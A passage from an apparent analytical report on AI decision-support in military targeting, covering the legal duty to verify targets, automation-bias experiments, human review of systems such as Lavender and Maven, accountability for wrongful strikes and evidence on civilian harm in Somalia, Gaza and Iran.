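The planners might answer that they had no time to check every old entry because US forces were to strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. According to the Arms Control Association, the White House total for the first 38 days included over 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets.

The time available to check each target on a list depends on how many people do the checking. If verifying a target takes two hours, 50 analysts can check 1,000 targets in a 40-hour week. If new software raises the list to 3,000 targets, the army must triple the number of analysts, allow three weeks for the work, or cut the time per target to 40 minutes.

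The case for accepting less checking is that what counts as "feasible" depends on the circumstances at the time. In the first hours of a war, an air force needs to destroy air defences before they shoot down its aircraft. A mobile missile launcher may fire or drive away while an analyst waits for another image. The law does not require a commander to spend an hour on a check when the delay would make the strike pointless.

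An attacker usually controls how quickly it strikes fixed buildings. The United States and Israel chose the day the war began, and US planners chose how many targets to strike that day. If an army could reduce its duty to verify targets by nominating them faster than its staff could check them, it would gain legally from having too few staff. Article 57 also applies to each objective the army attacks, so every building needs the same verification, however long the target list is.

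As software proposes more targets, each hour of checking holds up more strikes, so the same check seems more burdensome under Wolf's comparison of benefit and cost. The longer list also contains more mistakes, but a commander who considers one target at a time will not see that. A check that would protect the people in a particular building may therefore no longer seem worthwhile, even though the risk to them has not changed.

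A commander should therefore consider other ways to make time for verification. The army can move staff from nominating targets to checking them, automate the comparison with public maps, or postpone strikes on fixed targets that nobody has verified. Article 57 does not explicitly require an army to add checkers, and a small force resisting an invasion may have none to add. The United States could hardly claim such a shortage in a war it had prepared for. If its analysts could not update every entry in time, it could have left the outdated ones off the first day's list, since a building would still be there a week later.

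Faster software can also raise the legal standard, because an army that can call up images and records in a minute can hardly claim that it is impractical to look at them before a strike.

### When an honest mistake is lawful

An attacker can kill civilians by mistake without breaking the law. For example, an army might watch an ammunition depot for several days, study the latest images and then bomb it, unaware that a displaced family had slipped inside the night before. Its belief that no civilians were inside would be mistaken, but honest and reasonable, and it would have done what it feasibly could to test that belief.

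An honest belief that a target is military does not satisfy the duty to verify it. The officers who planned the Minab strike may have sincerely believed that the building was military, but they relied on an entry about ten years old for a building they could have checked, and a reasonable officer would not have done that. Just Security treats the failure to verify as a separate violation from the attack on a civilian object. A state can therefore break the law of war and owe reparations even if nobody meant to hit civilians.

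Whether anyone committed a crime is a separate question. The table compares four versions of an attack on a building that turns out to be full of civilians.

| What the attackers did | Did they violate IHL? | Was it a war crime? |
|---|---|---|
| Made every feasible check, but a family had moved in unseen | No | No |
| Honestly relied on an old entry they could easily have checked | Yes, the duty to verify | Probably not |
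| Received a warning that it might be a school and attacked without looking | Yes, the duty to verify at least | Disputed, because lawyers disagree about recklessness |
| Knew it was a working school with no military use | Yes, distinction | Yes |

The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, makes it a crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilian objects. The statute generally requires intent and knowledge, so an honest mistake can be a defence even if it was careless. Neither the United States nor Iran is a party, but many American allies are. Just Security concludes that the known facts of Minab fall well short of this crime. It considers Article 92 of the US military's criminal code a more realistic basis for prosecution, because that article punishes negligent dereliction of duty. Article 92 covers only uniformed personnel, so it would not apply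 to a civilian analyst who left the entry unchanged.

The UN mission took a harsher view in September, finding reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, according to Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*. The mission called the failure to identify the school "beyond mere negligence" and held that the United States had been reckless, which in law means knowingly taking a serious risk. In its 1987 commentary on AP I, the ICRC also accepts that recklessness can make a violation wilful. However, the mission is not a court, and "reasonable grounds" is a much lower standard than proof at a criminal trial.

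The two assessments concern different crimes and different mental states, so both could be right. If an officer read that the building might be a school and approved the target anyway, the case for recklessness is strong. If none of the planners opened the tool containing the analyst's note, that is better evidence of a badly designed system than of a reckless officer, and it may be impossible to convict anyone even though the state broke the law.

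A commander who uses a scoring system has a weaker claim that killing a civilian was an honest mistake. The planners at Minab may not have known that one of their entries was wrong. A commander who approves a list with a measured error rate of 10 per cent knows that about one name in ten belongs to a civilian, though not which one. The commander may sincerely believe that each man is probably a fighter. But if a feasible check would have picked out many of the civilians and the commander chose to skip it, the commander knowingly accepted the risk of their deaths.

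## Human approval as a safeguard

When critics object to target lists with known errors, armed forces usually answer that a human approves every strike. The duties in Article 57 fall on people, and an alert officer can notice that a building on the list is a school. The protection this offers depends on what the officer does before approving the strike.

### From a click to a judgement

| Form of approval | What the officer does | Errors it can catch |
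|---|---|---|
| Formal click | Approves because the procedure requires a name in the box | None, except by luck |
| Plausibility check | Looks at the system's own output for something obviously wrong | A woman on a list of male fighters, or coordinates in the sea |
| Review of the evidence | Goes back to the calls, images and records behind the output | A misheard call, or two men's records merged into one |
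| Independent judgement | Also consults sources the system did not use, and forms a separate view | Errors in the data that the system relied on |

To judge independently, the approving officer needs time, access to the evidence, the skill to assess it and real authority to refuse. An officer who formally has that authority may still hesitate to use it if superiors keep asking why the target list is so short.

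*Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Just Security, 2026) questions whether people who must validate hundreds of recommendations under time pressure can exercise independent judgement at all. It also casts doubt on whether someone who approves only the final output, without examining the data and assumptions behind it, has meaningful control.

Whether an attack is lawful often depends on a technical detail, such as who was carrying a phone that week. This complicates the more hopeful view that software can take over the technical detail and leave people more time for larger questions, such as lawfulness. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes that outcome as what would happen "in a perfect world".

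### Twenty seconds per name

One Israeli officer told +972 Magazine that he spent about 20 seconds on each name Lavender produced. At that pace, 20 officers working eight-hour days could review all 37,000 names in less than a day and a half. At ten minutes per name, they would need almost 39 days.

Israel describes a stricter process. According to an article in *JUSTICE*, the journal of an international association of Jewish lawyers, the army's intelligence directorate has a standing procedure under which a trained and authorised analyst must always make the identification, and only a commander may then decide to use force. The article acknowledges automation bias as a challenge. The NZ Herald's account also describes two steps: an analyst vets a recommendation, and a senior officer adds it to the army's bank of targets.

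Both accounts could be true, because a rule about who must approve a target does not determine how long that person spends on it. A trained, authorised analyst can approve a name in 20 seconds. The army could settle the matter by publishing how long its analysts typically had each file open.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, think the early reports of decisions made within seconds were probably wrong. Citing the Washington Post, they say the army's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders were willing to accept. If so, the most important human decision was a commander's choice of that level, made before any analyst opened a file. The commander exercised real judgement about a whole list of people, but did not assess each person on it.

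### What experiments show about automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. It can lead people to act on bad advice, or to miss a problem because the machine gave no warning. The opposite tendency, which psychologists call algorithm aversion, is to reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

In the first experiment in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), 135 people acted as drone operators in a simulation. They saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, some marked as enemy and some as civilian, and then had to remember how one of them had been marked. A robot then agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58 per cent of the time and their decision about whether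 to kill 62 per cent of the time. Their accuracy fell from 72 to 54 per cent.

The experimenters designed the task to make people unsure, and they point out that it does not model real military procedure. Participants could not look at the marked image again or learn whether the robot's earlier opinions had been right. Giving some weight to a second opinion is reasonable in that position, but these participants relied heavily on one that was worthless.

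People seem to behave differently when they can see the evidence for themselves. For *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 Australian officer cadets video clips of a stranger approaching friendly troops with an object such as a rifle or a camera, and asked them to decide whether to shoot. Some clips carried labels like those an AI system would produce, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference to the cadets' decisions. The researchers had warned the cadets that labels could be wrong, which may have led some to ignore them.

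Automation bias also varies with people's knowledge of AI. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. People with a little knowledge of AI were the most prone to automation bias. Those with the least knowledge were slightly averse to AI, and those with the most were better at judging when to rely on it.

Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets' results with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer.

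In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. Those totals include trials in which the advice was right. When it was wrong, the rates were about 8 and 18 per cent, according to the paper's statistical model. Cadets also, sensibly, changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing. But the study's design cannot show that training caused the difference between cadets and the public, and the public had taken the test three years earlier.

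The paper also reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and the public in 45.1 per cent, which would make distrust of AI far more common than overtrust. Those figures are probably too high. The cadets' 516 trials are about as many as all the easier rounds in which they received AI advice, so the count seems to include rounds in which the advice matched a cadet's first answer.

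The largest military experiment is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky. They built a replica of a real targeting system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than from the system, especially if many civilians were likely to die. The difference disappeared when participants received more detailed information about the evidence. The researchers found no automation bias.

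This is good evidence against the assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a computer proposes. But a lower approval rate does not show that people are good at spotting mistakes. Suppose 100 names on a list of 1,000 belong to civilians, and two reviewers each reject 100 names. If the first rejects names at random, the list is still 10 per cent civilian. If 60 of the second reviewer's rejections are civilians, the civilian share falls to 4.4 per cent. Both reviewers have the same approval rate, but only the second is better than chance at identifying civilians. Similarly, explanations help civilians only if they make officers more willing to approve the right targets, not simply more willing to approve.

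A machine's advice can also influence moral judgements, which may have no correct answer to check against. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser, then chose how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. After the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which in this scenario meant sacrificing the civilians, 30 cadets moved towards that option, in almost the same proportion for both kinds of adviser. When the adviser then recommended the opposite, 28 of the 30 moved again. The study had no group without advice, so some cadets may have changed their answers simply because they were asked again. Still, the result is worrying for proportionality decisions, in which an officer has to weigh civilian lives against a military advantage.

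### How far the results apply to trained officers

The experiments differ most in whether participants could check the advice. Some participants could compare the aircraft with a guide or see the rifle on the screen, but Holbrook's participants could not look again at an image that had vanished. An officer checking a missile launcher in a photograph is in much the same position as the West Point cadets. An officer who sees only a man's name and score is closer to Holbrook's participants, because nothing on the screen shows whether the man is a fighter. Access to the man's calls would help if the officer had time to listen to them.

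None of these studies asked officers to review hundreds of names a day for months while their own side was taking casualties. *Black Box Warfare* comes closest in its participants and equipment, but the participants knew they were in a study. A reader commenting on *AI for Military Support*, a blog post by Schneier (2026), made this point and contrasted the study's result with the reported 20-second approvals. Officers may also check a system's nominations less carefully after seeing many correct ones in a row. Kahn and colleagues cite a research review which found that people made more errors from over-reliance with software that was always highly accurate than with software whose accuracy varied.

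The experiments also measure what people choose to do, whereas soldiers often follow instructions. If an army tells its staff to accept every name above a certain score, an analyst who does so is not showing automation bias. Kahn and colleagues make this distinction, and it fits reports that the army approved general use of Lavender's lists after checking a sample. Training analysts to be more sceptical would do little to correct a policy that does not require them to check.

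Researchers also know less about the mistakes people make when software gives them no advice or warning. The West Point experiment could not measure these, because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice. The problem in Minab was of this kind if, as reported, nothing alerted the planners that their entry for the school was out of date.

### When human review makes things worse

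Human review can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. The US Navy's inquiry described the system's part more narrowly, saying that its data correctly showed the plane climbing while crew members reported that it was descending towards them.

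Reviewers have their own prejudices too. According to a reader's summary of *Black Box Warfare* on Schneier's blog, participants who felt vengeful towards the enemy approved more strikes. Review also takes time, and the delay can lead to deaths when a crew is defending a city against incoming missiles. Bill Bender, a retired American general, supports congressional oversight but said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* that the hard part would be loosening restrictions quickly enough as the technology improves.

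These are good reasons to test the officer and the software together instead of assuming that adding a person makes a system safer, but weaker reasons to remove the person from decisions to attack people at home or in buildings. An officer who wrongly rejects an attack on a fighter has broken no rule, because IHL permits such attacks but does not require them, while one who wrongly approves an attack on a civilian may have broken several. A second opinion that can only stop a strike is therefore less dangerous to civilians than one that can also start it, although it may leave the army's own soldiers exposed to a fighter who was wrongly spared.

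Shereshevsky warns that destruction could increase even if officers reviewed every target perfectly. Armies have never attacked every lawful target, partly because they could not find them all. If analysts once found 100 lawful targets in a year and software now finds 50 a day, officers could check each one properly and still approve far more destruction than before. Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany propose presuming that a strike based on such a system is illegal if the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed limit. They recognise that the enemy might respond by placing more of its forces among civilians.

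### The ICRC's position

The ICRC called for a human-centred approach to military AI in its April 2025 submission to the UN. In June 2026 it restated its view that AI systems should support human decision-making, "rather than impair or replace it". The risk of impairment matters most for decision-support systems. An officer still formally makes the decision, but deciding well is harder when the system produces names faster than anyone can examine them.

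The ICRC names unreliability, unpredictability and over-reliance as the main risks of these systems. It also warns that an enemy may tamper with the data. A reviewer who sees only the system's own data would probably miss the tampering, which is another reason to consult an independent source. The ICRC's standard does not set a minimum time per target or list what an officer must see, so an army could endorse it without changing its procedures.

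### What the rules now require

Most existing and proposed rules started from weapons that fire by themselves and reach decision support only in part.

| Rule | What it covers | What it asks of people | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force | In force since 2012, updated in 2023 |
| Senate defence bill for 2027, Section 1647 | Autonomous weapons and AI used in targeting | "Ultimate human responsibility" | Proposal |
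| House defence bill for 2027, Section 1524 | Would extend the directive to AI that recommends or materially influences decisions on force | Human responsibility and intervention, training and traceable decisions | Proposal |
| Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI | Military AI in general | Training to reduce automation bias | Not binding; nearly 60 states had endorsed it by October 2024 |
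| Planned UN rules | Autonomous weapons | Still to be negotiated | Drafting agreed in November 2026 |

The House provision would make the biggest difference to target lists, because it expressly covers target development and recommendations to attack. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that it would be a "big change". The provision leaves the Pentagon to write the detailed rules.

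Under the Senate's definition, people have ultimate responsibility if they can oversee the system's use of force and step in or stop it, make sure that it follows the law, and understand the operational context. The first part of this definition suits a drone in flight better than a program that lists names. A program like Lavender does not use force, and an officer can always decline a name, so even a 20-second check might satisfy that part. The bill's other provisions are stricter and would require the Pentagon to sort systems into two tiers by the level of human judgement they need, train staff to question and override outputs, and keep a record of failures.

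Just Security points out that none of the Senate proposals specifies how much time or information a reviewer needs or addresses the pace of AI-enabled operations. One of them, Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act, would ban autonomous weapons that kill without appropriate human judgement. The Pentagon could waive the ban only in extraordinary circumstances, and only if the weapons made no more errors than trained operators. The Senate's defence bill keeps the ban but drops the waiver. A similar comparison with trained operators would be useful for target lists.

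In July 2026 the House and Senate were preparing to vote on their versions of the defence bill. Negotiators must then agree on a single text, which Congress usually passes in December or January, so either clause could still change or be dropped.

Governments at the UN agreed on 21 November 2026 to start developing rules on autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. Experts have two years to draft the rules, The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Governments did not decide whether the rules will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

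If the drafters cover only autonomous weapons, the rules will not apply to a system that gives an officer a list to approve, however quickly the officer approves it. States could then avoid the rules by having a person click to approve. A practical argument for the narrow scope is that states that needed 13 years to agree to draft rules for autonomous weapons might never agree on rules for all military software. Decision support also comes up in separate UN talks on military AI in general. In a briefing for those talks in June 2026, Human Rights Watch warned that armed forces were adopting AI faster than they could test it, so that the battlefield had become a testing ground.

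### Limits set by a supplier

Companies can also write limits into their contracts, as Anthropic tried to do for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The Pentagon argued that it should be free to use Anthropic's model for any lawful purpose and that a supplier should not have a veto over military operations. Anthropic argued that current models were not reliable enough to control weapons without human oversight, and that mass surveillance of Americans threatened their liberties. According to Bechrakis (2026) in *Code of War*, a federal judge blocked the Pentagon on 26 March 2026 from labelling the company a supply chain risk.

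An elected government is accountable for its armed forces in a way that a company is not, but a company need not sell a product for a use it considers unsafe. Contract limits protect civilians only weakly, because a government can change suppliers. The Pentagon made an agreement with OpenAI after the dispute, and in June a Pentagon official told a court that xAI's model Grok had contributed to Maven's work on strikes against 2,000 targets in 96 hours.

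### Who answers for a wrongful strike

The state's responsibility is the clearest. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a party to a conflict is responsible for everything its armed forces do and must pay compensation for violations "if the case demands". This applies whether the error began with an analyst, a commander or software. Victims may still receive nothing, because states rarely admit violations and national courts often refuse to hear claims against foreign governments.

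Criminal responsibility requires a guilty person, but an AI pipeline can divide the relevant knowledge among several people. An engineer may know the error rate, an analyst may know that a particular file contains little evidence, and the commander who orders the strike may know neither. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), a reply to Heller, argues that human and machine errors have become hard to separate, so accountability should cover the whole system of people and technology. That approach works well for a state or a military inquiry, but a criminal court still has to decide what each defendant did and knew.

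Under the Rome Statute, military commanders can also be guilty of their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known of the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. But a subordinate must first have committed a crime. An analyst who honestly believed a wrong score may not have committed one, and software is not a subordinate whom a court can find guilty. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, warn of an "accountability chasm". Some lawyers would close it with strict liability, which does not require proof of a guilty mind. Scharf and Bazzy would instead have judges adapt the existing rules on commanders and accomplices.

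The International Criminal Court may have an opportunity to do so. Its 2024 arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and former defence minister Yoav Gallant allege that they are responsible as civilian superiors for intentional attacks on civilians in Gaza. Opinio Juris' *Netanyahu and Gallant ICC Arrest Warrants* (2024) suggests that judges might have to examine how the army used its AI targeting systems. Responsibility is harder to prove for civilian superiors than for military commanders, because prosecutors must show that the superior knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

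The least settled question is whether suppliers share responsibility. Arms makers have long sold weapons and left their use to the buyer, but AI systems may need constant monitoring and updates while an army is using them, as SIPRI's *The military AI industry's involvement in armed conflict* (2026) explains. Armies without enough technical knowledge may also depend on the supplier's advice. *Contemporary accomplices* (2026), on the ICRC's Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog, considers whether providers of AI targeting systems could be criminally liable under the Rome Statute.

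The court can try a company's executives and engineers but not the company itself. To convict them of aiding a war crime, prosecutors would normally have to show that the defendants helped "for the purpose of facilitating" it, and someone who sells software for profit can deny that purpose. The case would be weak against executives whose company sold general cloud storage years before a war. It would be stronger against an engineer who learned during the war that a list included rescuers and then lowered the cut-off score because the army wanted more names.

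## Evidence on harm to civilians

A court can decide who is to blame for one strike, but only evidence from many strikes can show whether AI has weakened the protection of civilians in general. People who say it has may mean that wars now harm more civilians, that AI is one cause of the increase, or that the legal standard has loosened.

These claims need different evidence. Civilian deaths may rise simply because there are more wars, so researchers need to count attacks as well as deaths, using the same method over time. To show that AI contributed, they also need to know which attacks involved it and what would have happened without it. Evidence of a looser legal standard would come from treaties, manuals, judgments and the reasons states give for their attacks.

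### Somalia before and after Maven

According to Katrina Manson, Project Maven's image-recognition software reached Baledogle airbase in Somalia in December 2017. US special forces were stationed there for a campaign against al-Shabaab, an Islamist insurgent group. *Maven's dawn* (2026), by the journalist Namir Shabibi, uses Airwars' records of alleged US strikes to compare the two years before that date with the two years after. Airwars published the study jointly with The Intercept. The figures come from a summary of the study, Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), except for the death rate, which is calculated from them.

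| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per 100 strikes | 39 | 52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier death rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the extra strikes account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The higher death rate accounts for the other 19.

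The rise in harm per strike is less certain. One in seven is about nine of the 64 earlier strikes, and one in five is about 31 of the 153 later ones. With numbers this small, the difference could easily be due to chance.

The United States had also changed its rules for strikes in Somalia shortly before Maven arrived. In March 2017 President Trump designated parts of the country an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had previously required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules and let lower-ranking officers approve strikes. Amnesty International's *The Hidden US War in Somalia* reports that the number of strikes then rose sharply. ACLED, an organisation that tracks political violence, dates the escalation to July 2017, five months before Maven's arrival.

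The "before" period therefore mixes more than a year of strict rules with several months of loose ones. Comparing three periods would be more informative: strict rules, loose rules without Maven, and loose rules with Maven. But the middle period is short, and US Africa Command counted only 35 strikes in all of 2017, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* (2019).

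The command also disputes reports of civilian deaths, saying that al-Shabaab has used old or doctored footage and forced residents to make false claims. Yet The Intercept (2020) found that the command's internal documents listed seven reports of attacks that had allegedly killed or wounded at least 18 civilians in the first half of 2019, while the command publicly acknowledged none for that year. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that Airwars, by using broad criteria, may attribute other countries' strikes to the United States. If such errors were equally common in both periods, they would inflate both totals without greatly changing the comparison.

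Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed to the increase, and concludes in The Intercept's version of the study that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The data support that conclusion. They are consistent with Maven adding to the deaths by finding more targets, which it was partly intended to do, but also with a small improvement in accuracy that the looser rules concealed.

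### Attacks with a known role for AI

Accounts of individual attacks can show how AI contributed, but not how often. In October 2019, US special forces raided the Syrian compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two men died, and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. Barakat told NPR that they were farm workers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

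If Barakat's account is correct, the software detected the vehicle correctly, and the error was treating the people inside as a threat. This case would count as a success in a measure of how accurately Maven detects vehicles.

American officials have seldom linked AI to particular strikes, but after attacks in Iraq in February 2024, Schuyler Moore, US Central Command's chief technology officer, said that Maven had helped identify the targets. Airwars identified one of the dead as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, and the Pentagon later admitted that the strikes had killed a civilian. When journalists asked about AI's role in the strikes, Central Command said it "did not know", according to The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026). If the command kept no record of that role, even an official inquiry might be unable to determine whether the software contributed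 to al-Rawi's death.

AI's role is easier to establish when a weapon chooses its own target. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians running for shelter in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. Moffett (2026), in *Faster, not wiser*, says that the drone was beyond its operators' control and that its software had learned to seek out fuel canisters, some of which were near a petrol station. The drone missed its target and exploded near the civilians.

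### The refugee council's findings

The Norwegian Refugee Council, an aid organisation, looked for patterns of harm across six places where it works: the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Gaza, Iran, Lebanon, Sudan and Ukraine. In *Speed, Scale and Disregard* (McAvoy, Rogers and Gillard, 2026), it reports that armed forces are carrying out more strikes, faster and with less rigorous checks. It also finds that AI produces targets more quickly than people can validate them, and that this displaces safeguards needed to comply with the law.

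The report also finds that drones have become the largest cause of civilian deaths in several of these conflicts. In Sudan, they caused nearly three-quarters of the civilian deaths UN monitors documented in the first ten months of 2026, according to Global Rift's *The Vanishing Front Line* (2026). In Ukraine, civilian casualties from short-range drones more than doubled between 2024 and 2025. These findings are strong evidence that drones are harming more civilians, but they don't establish much about AI's role, because a person can fly a drone and choose its target without AI.

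The council's method suits its purpose of finding causes of harm that governments and aid agencies can address. It cannot isolate the effect of AI, because the council selected places where it was already helping displaced people and did not compare them with similar wars fought without AI. The council also identifies causes that do not require new technology, such as sieges, heavy explosives in cities and deliberate attacks on civilians. It counts around 130 active conflicts worldwide, more than twice as many as 15 years ago, which would raise the total harm even if each war were no more dangerous than before.

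### Who died in Gaza

By 7 May 2026, health officials in Gaza had listed the names of 72,835 people killed since October 2023. Tech for Palestine's *Killed in Gaza* breaks the list down by age and sex. Women, children and elderly men make up just over half of the dead. The others are adult men, and the list does not show which of them were fighters.

In May 2025 a classified Israeli intelligence database listed 8,900 named members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad as dead or "probably dead", while Gaza's total death toll was about 53,000. From these figures, Graham-Harrison and Abraham (2025) conclude in *Revealed* that 83 per cent of the dead were civilians. According to +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, the army considered 7,330 of the listed deaths certain, and a source said that a specific piece of intelligence supported each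 of these. The reporters obtained the totals but not the names or the intelligence.

Israel told the Guardian that the figures were incorrect and did not reflect the data in the army's systems. Al Jazeera's *Did Israel know over 80 percent of those it killed in Gaza* notes that Israel did not specify which figures were wrong or which systems it meant. Israel's public counts have also varied. In November 2023 a senior security official suggested that the army had killed 20,000 people, most of them fighters, but a month later the count of fighters killed had fallen to 7,860.

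The database may omit fighters whom the army killed without learning their names. If the army killed as many unnamed fighters as named ones, civilians would still be about two-thirds of the dead. The civilian share would fall to half only if another 17,600 of the dead were fighters missing from the database. But if Israel's definition of an operative included people without a combat role, the civilian share under the ICRC's test would be higher than 83 per cent. The exact figure is uncertain, but most of the dead were very likely civilians.

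This evidence supports the claim of extensive civilian harm, but it does not show how much AI contributed. Israel also reportedly raised the number of civilian deaths it would accept for each Hamas operative it attacked from one to 15, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*. According to the Palestinian Information Center (2026), Haaretz reported in October 2026 that officers could approve attacks expected to harm 20 civilians without asking a senior commander. The Center is a partisan site, so its account deserves some caution.

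A simplified example shows why these limits matter. Suppose an army bombs 1,000 men at home, 100 of whom are civilians it has mistaken for fighters, and each bomb also kills four relatives or neighbours. The attacks kill 4,100 civilians. If the army avoided every mistaken identification, it would bomb 900 homes and kill 3,600 civilians. If it made the same mistakes but chose times and weapons that killed only one bystander per strike, it would kill 1,100. In this example, a strict limit on incidental deaths saves 3,000 civilians, compared with 500 saved by perfect identification.

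AI can still make a permissive limit deadlier by supplying more targets. A Washington Post investigation, which the magazine summarises, found that Israel used AI to generate targets and keep up the pace of its strikes after it exhausted a list compiled before the war.

### Iran and the effect of rare mistakes

Evidence on the 2026 war in Iran is better for individual attacks than for the whole campaign. In the weeks after the strike on the school in Minab, air strikes hit nearly two dozen more schools and ten hospitals, according to Noema's *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*. Those figures do not include the number of people killed at these protected sites. They also cover a joint American and Israeli campaign, so they cannot be used to calculate a rate for US strikes alone.

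A few very deadly attacks can account for most of a campaign's death toll. Airwars counts at least 157 dead at Minab, more than its minimum civilian toll for all 217 strikes in its four-year comparison of Somalia. In Yemen, the Pentagon has accepted that two strikes in 2025 killed more than 140 civilians, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). A new system could therefore appear safe for thousands of strikes and still cause a disaster, or appear dangerous because of a single old error.

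Comparing strikes within the Iran war is also difficult. Brian Hudson, in an opinion article for Foreign Policy in Focus, says that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes. If so, there are hardly any US strikes without Maven to compare them with. A comparison with an earlier war would have to account for different targets, weapons and cities.

### The case that AI protects civilians

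AI could reduce harm mainly by correcting a mistaken identification before an attack and by showing who else would be in danger. The best-described tool for the second purpose is Palantir's Collateral Concern Check Framework, which searches the area around a proposed target for places such as schools, hospitals and homes. It always searches the No Strike List, a worldwide register of protected sites. Commanders choose the radius and any other sources to search, and can require several checks before a strike.

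Palantir's engineers acknowledge that the No Strike List can be out of date. They want to supplement it with phone locations, social media posts and reports from aid workers, which software can search much faster than people. Such a search might have flagged the school in Minab.

Lauren Spink of CIVIC thinks AI could also improve predictions of the damage a weapon will do to buildings and essential services, by accounting for local construction materials and terrain. But Spink sees a tension between the speed AI offers and the time an army needs to understand where civilians are.

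David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who helped run the air war in Afghanistan, supports these tools for a different reason. In 2015, planners told him that approving a target in Syria could take more than 45 days, partly because some strikes required complete certainty that no civilian would be harmed. Better information might let commanders approve such attacks sooner. But Deptula doubts that the tools would be useful in a war with China, where the United States might attack thousands of targets a day. An army would be most tempted to skip automated checks in such a war, when it would also need them most.

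Both governments say that people remain in charge and that their attacks are lawful. Israel has also said that its tools minimise collateral damage. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that its technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". None of these statements includes a measured reduction in deaths. Palantir's demonstrations show that its software can find a school on a list, but not how often officers cancel a strike as a result. In the Pentagon figures published in 2024, human analysts identified objects more accurately than Maven did.

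The lack of a measured success does not prove that the tools fail, because casualty records can easily miss the benefits of caution. In 2010, fighters were firing on a convoy from buildings in an Afghan town. The American pilot Houston Cantwell and a wingman decided not to bomb the buildings because they feared killing civilians nearby. A count of civilian deaths does not record that decision, and it would also miss strikes that an officer cancelled because of the output of the software.

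### Whether the law itself has loosened

The written rules have not weakened. Additional Protocol I still requires attackers to verify their targets, and the Pentagon's 2023 revision of its manual strengthened the presumption that people are civilians. The "near certainty" rule for Somalia was an American policy that went beyond what international humanitarian law requires, so abandoning it removed a protection for civilians without changing the law.

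A rule remains law even when states break it. In its 1986 judgment in *Nicaragua v. United States*, the International Court of Justice held that a state confirms a rule when it defends its conduct by appealing to exceptions within it. When Israel and the United States say they attack only lawful targets, they accept that the law forbids attacking other targets.

The stronger argument for legal erosion is that the meaning of "reasonable" and "feasible" could shift. If armies routinely approve targets after a brief check and courts never object, lawyers may come to regard that check as what a reasonable commander would do. McAvoy and colleagues see a similar danger in broad definitions of military objectives, especially when states include objects that merely help the enemy sustain its war. Evidence that the standard had changed would have to come from states or courts openly accepting these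 practices as lawful. Secret practice is weak evidence because other states cannot object to what they do not know about.

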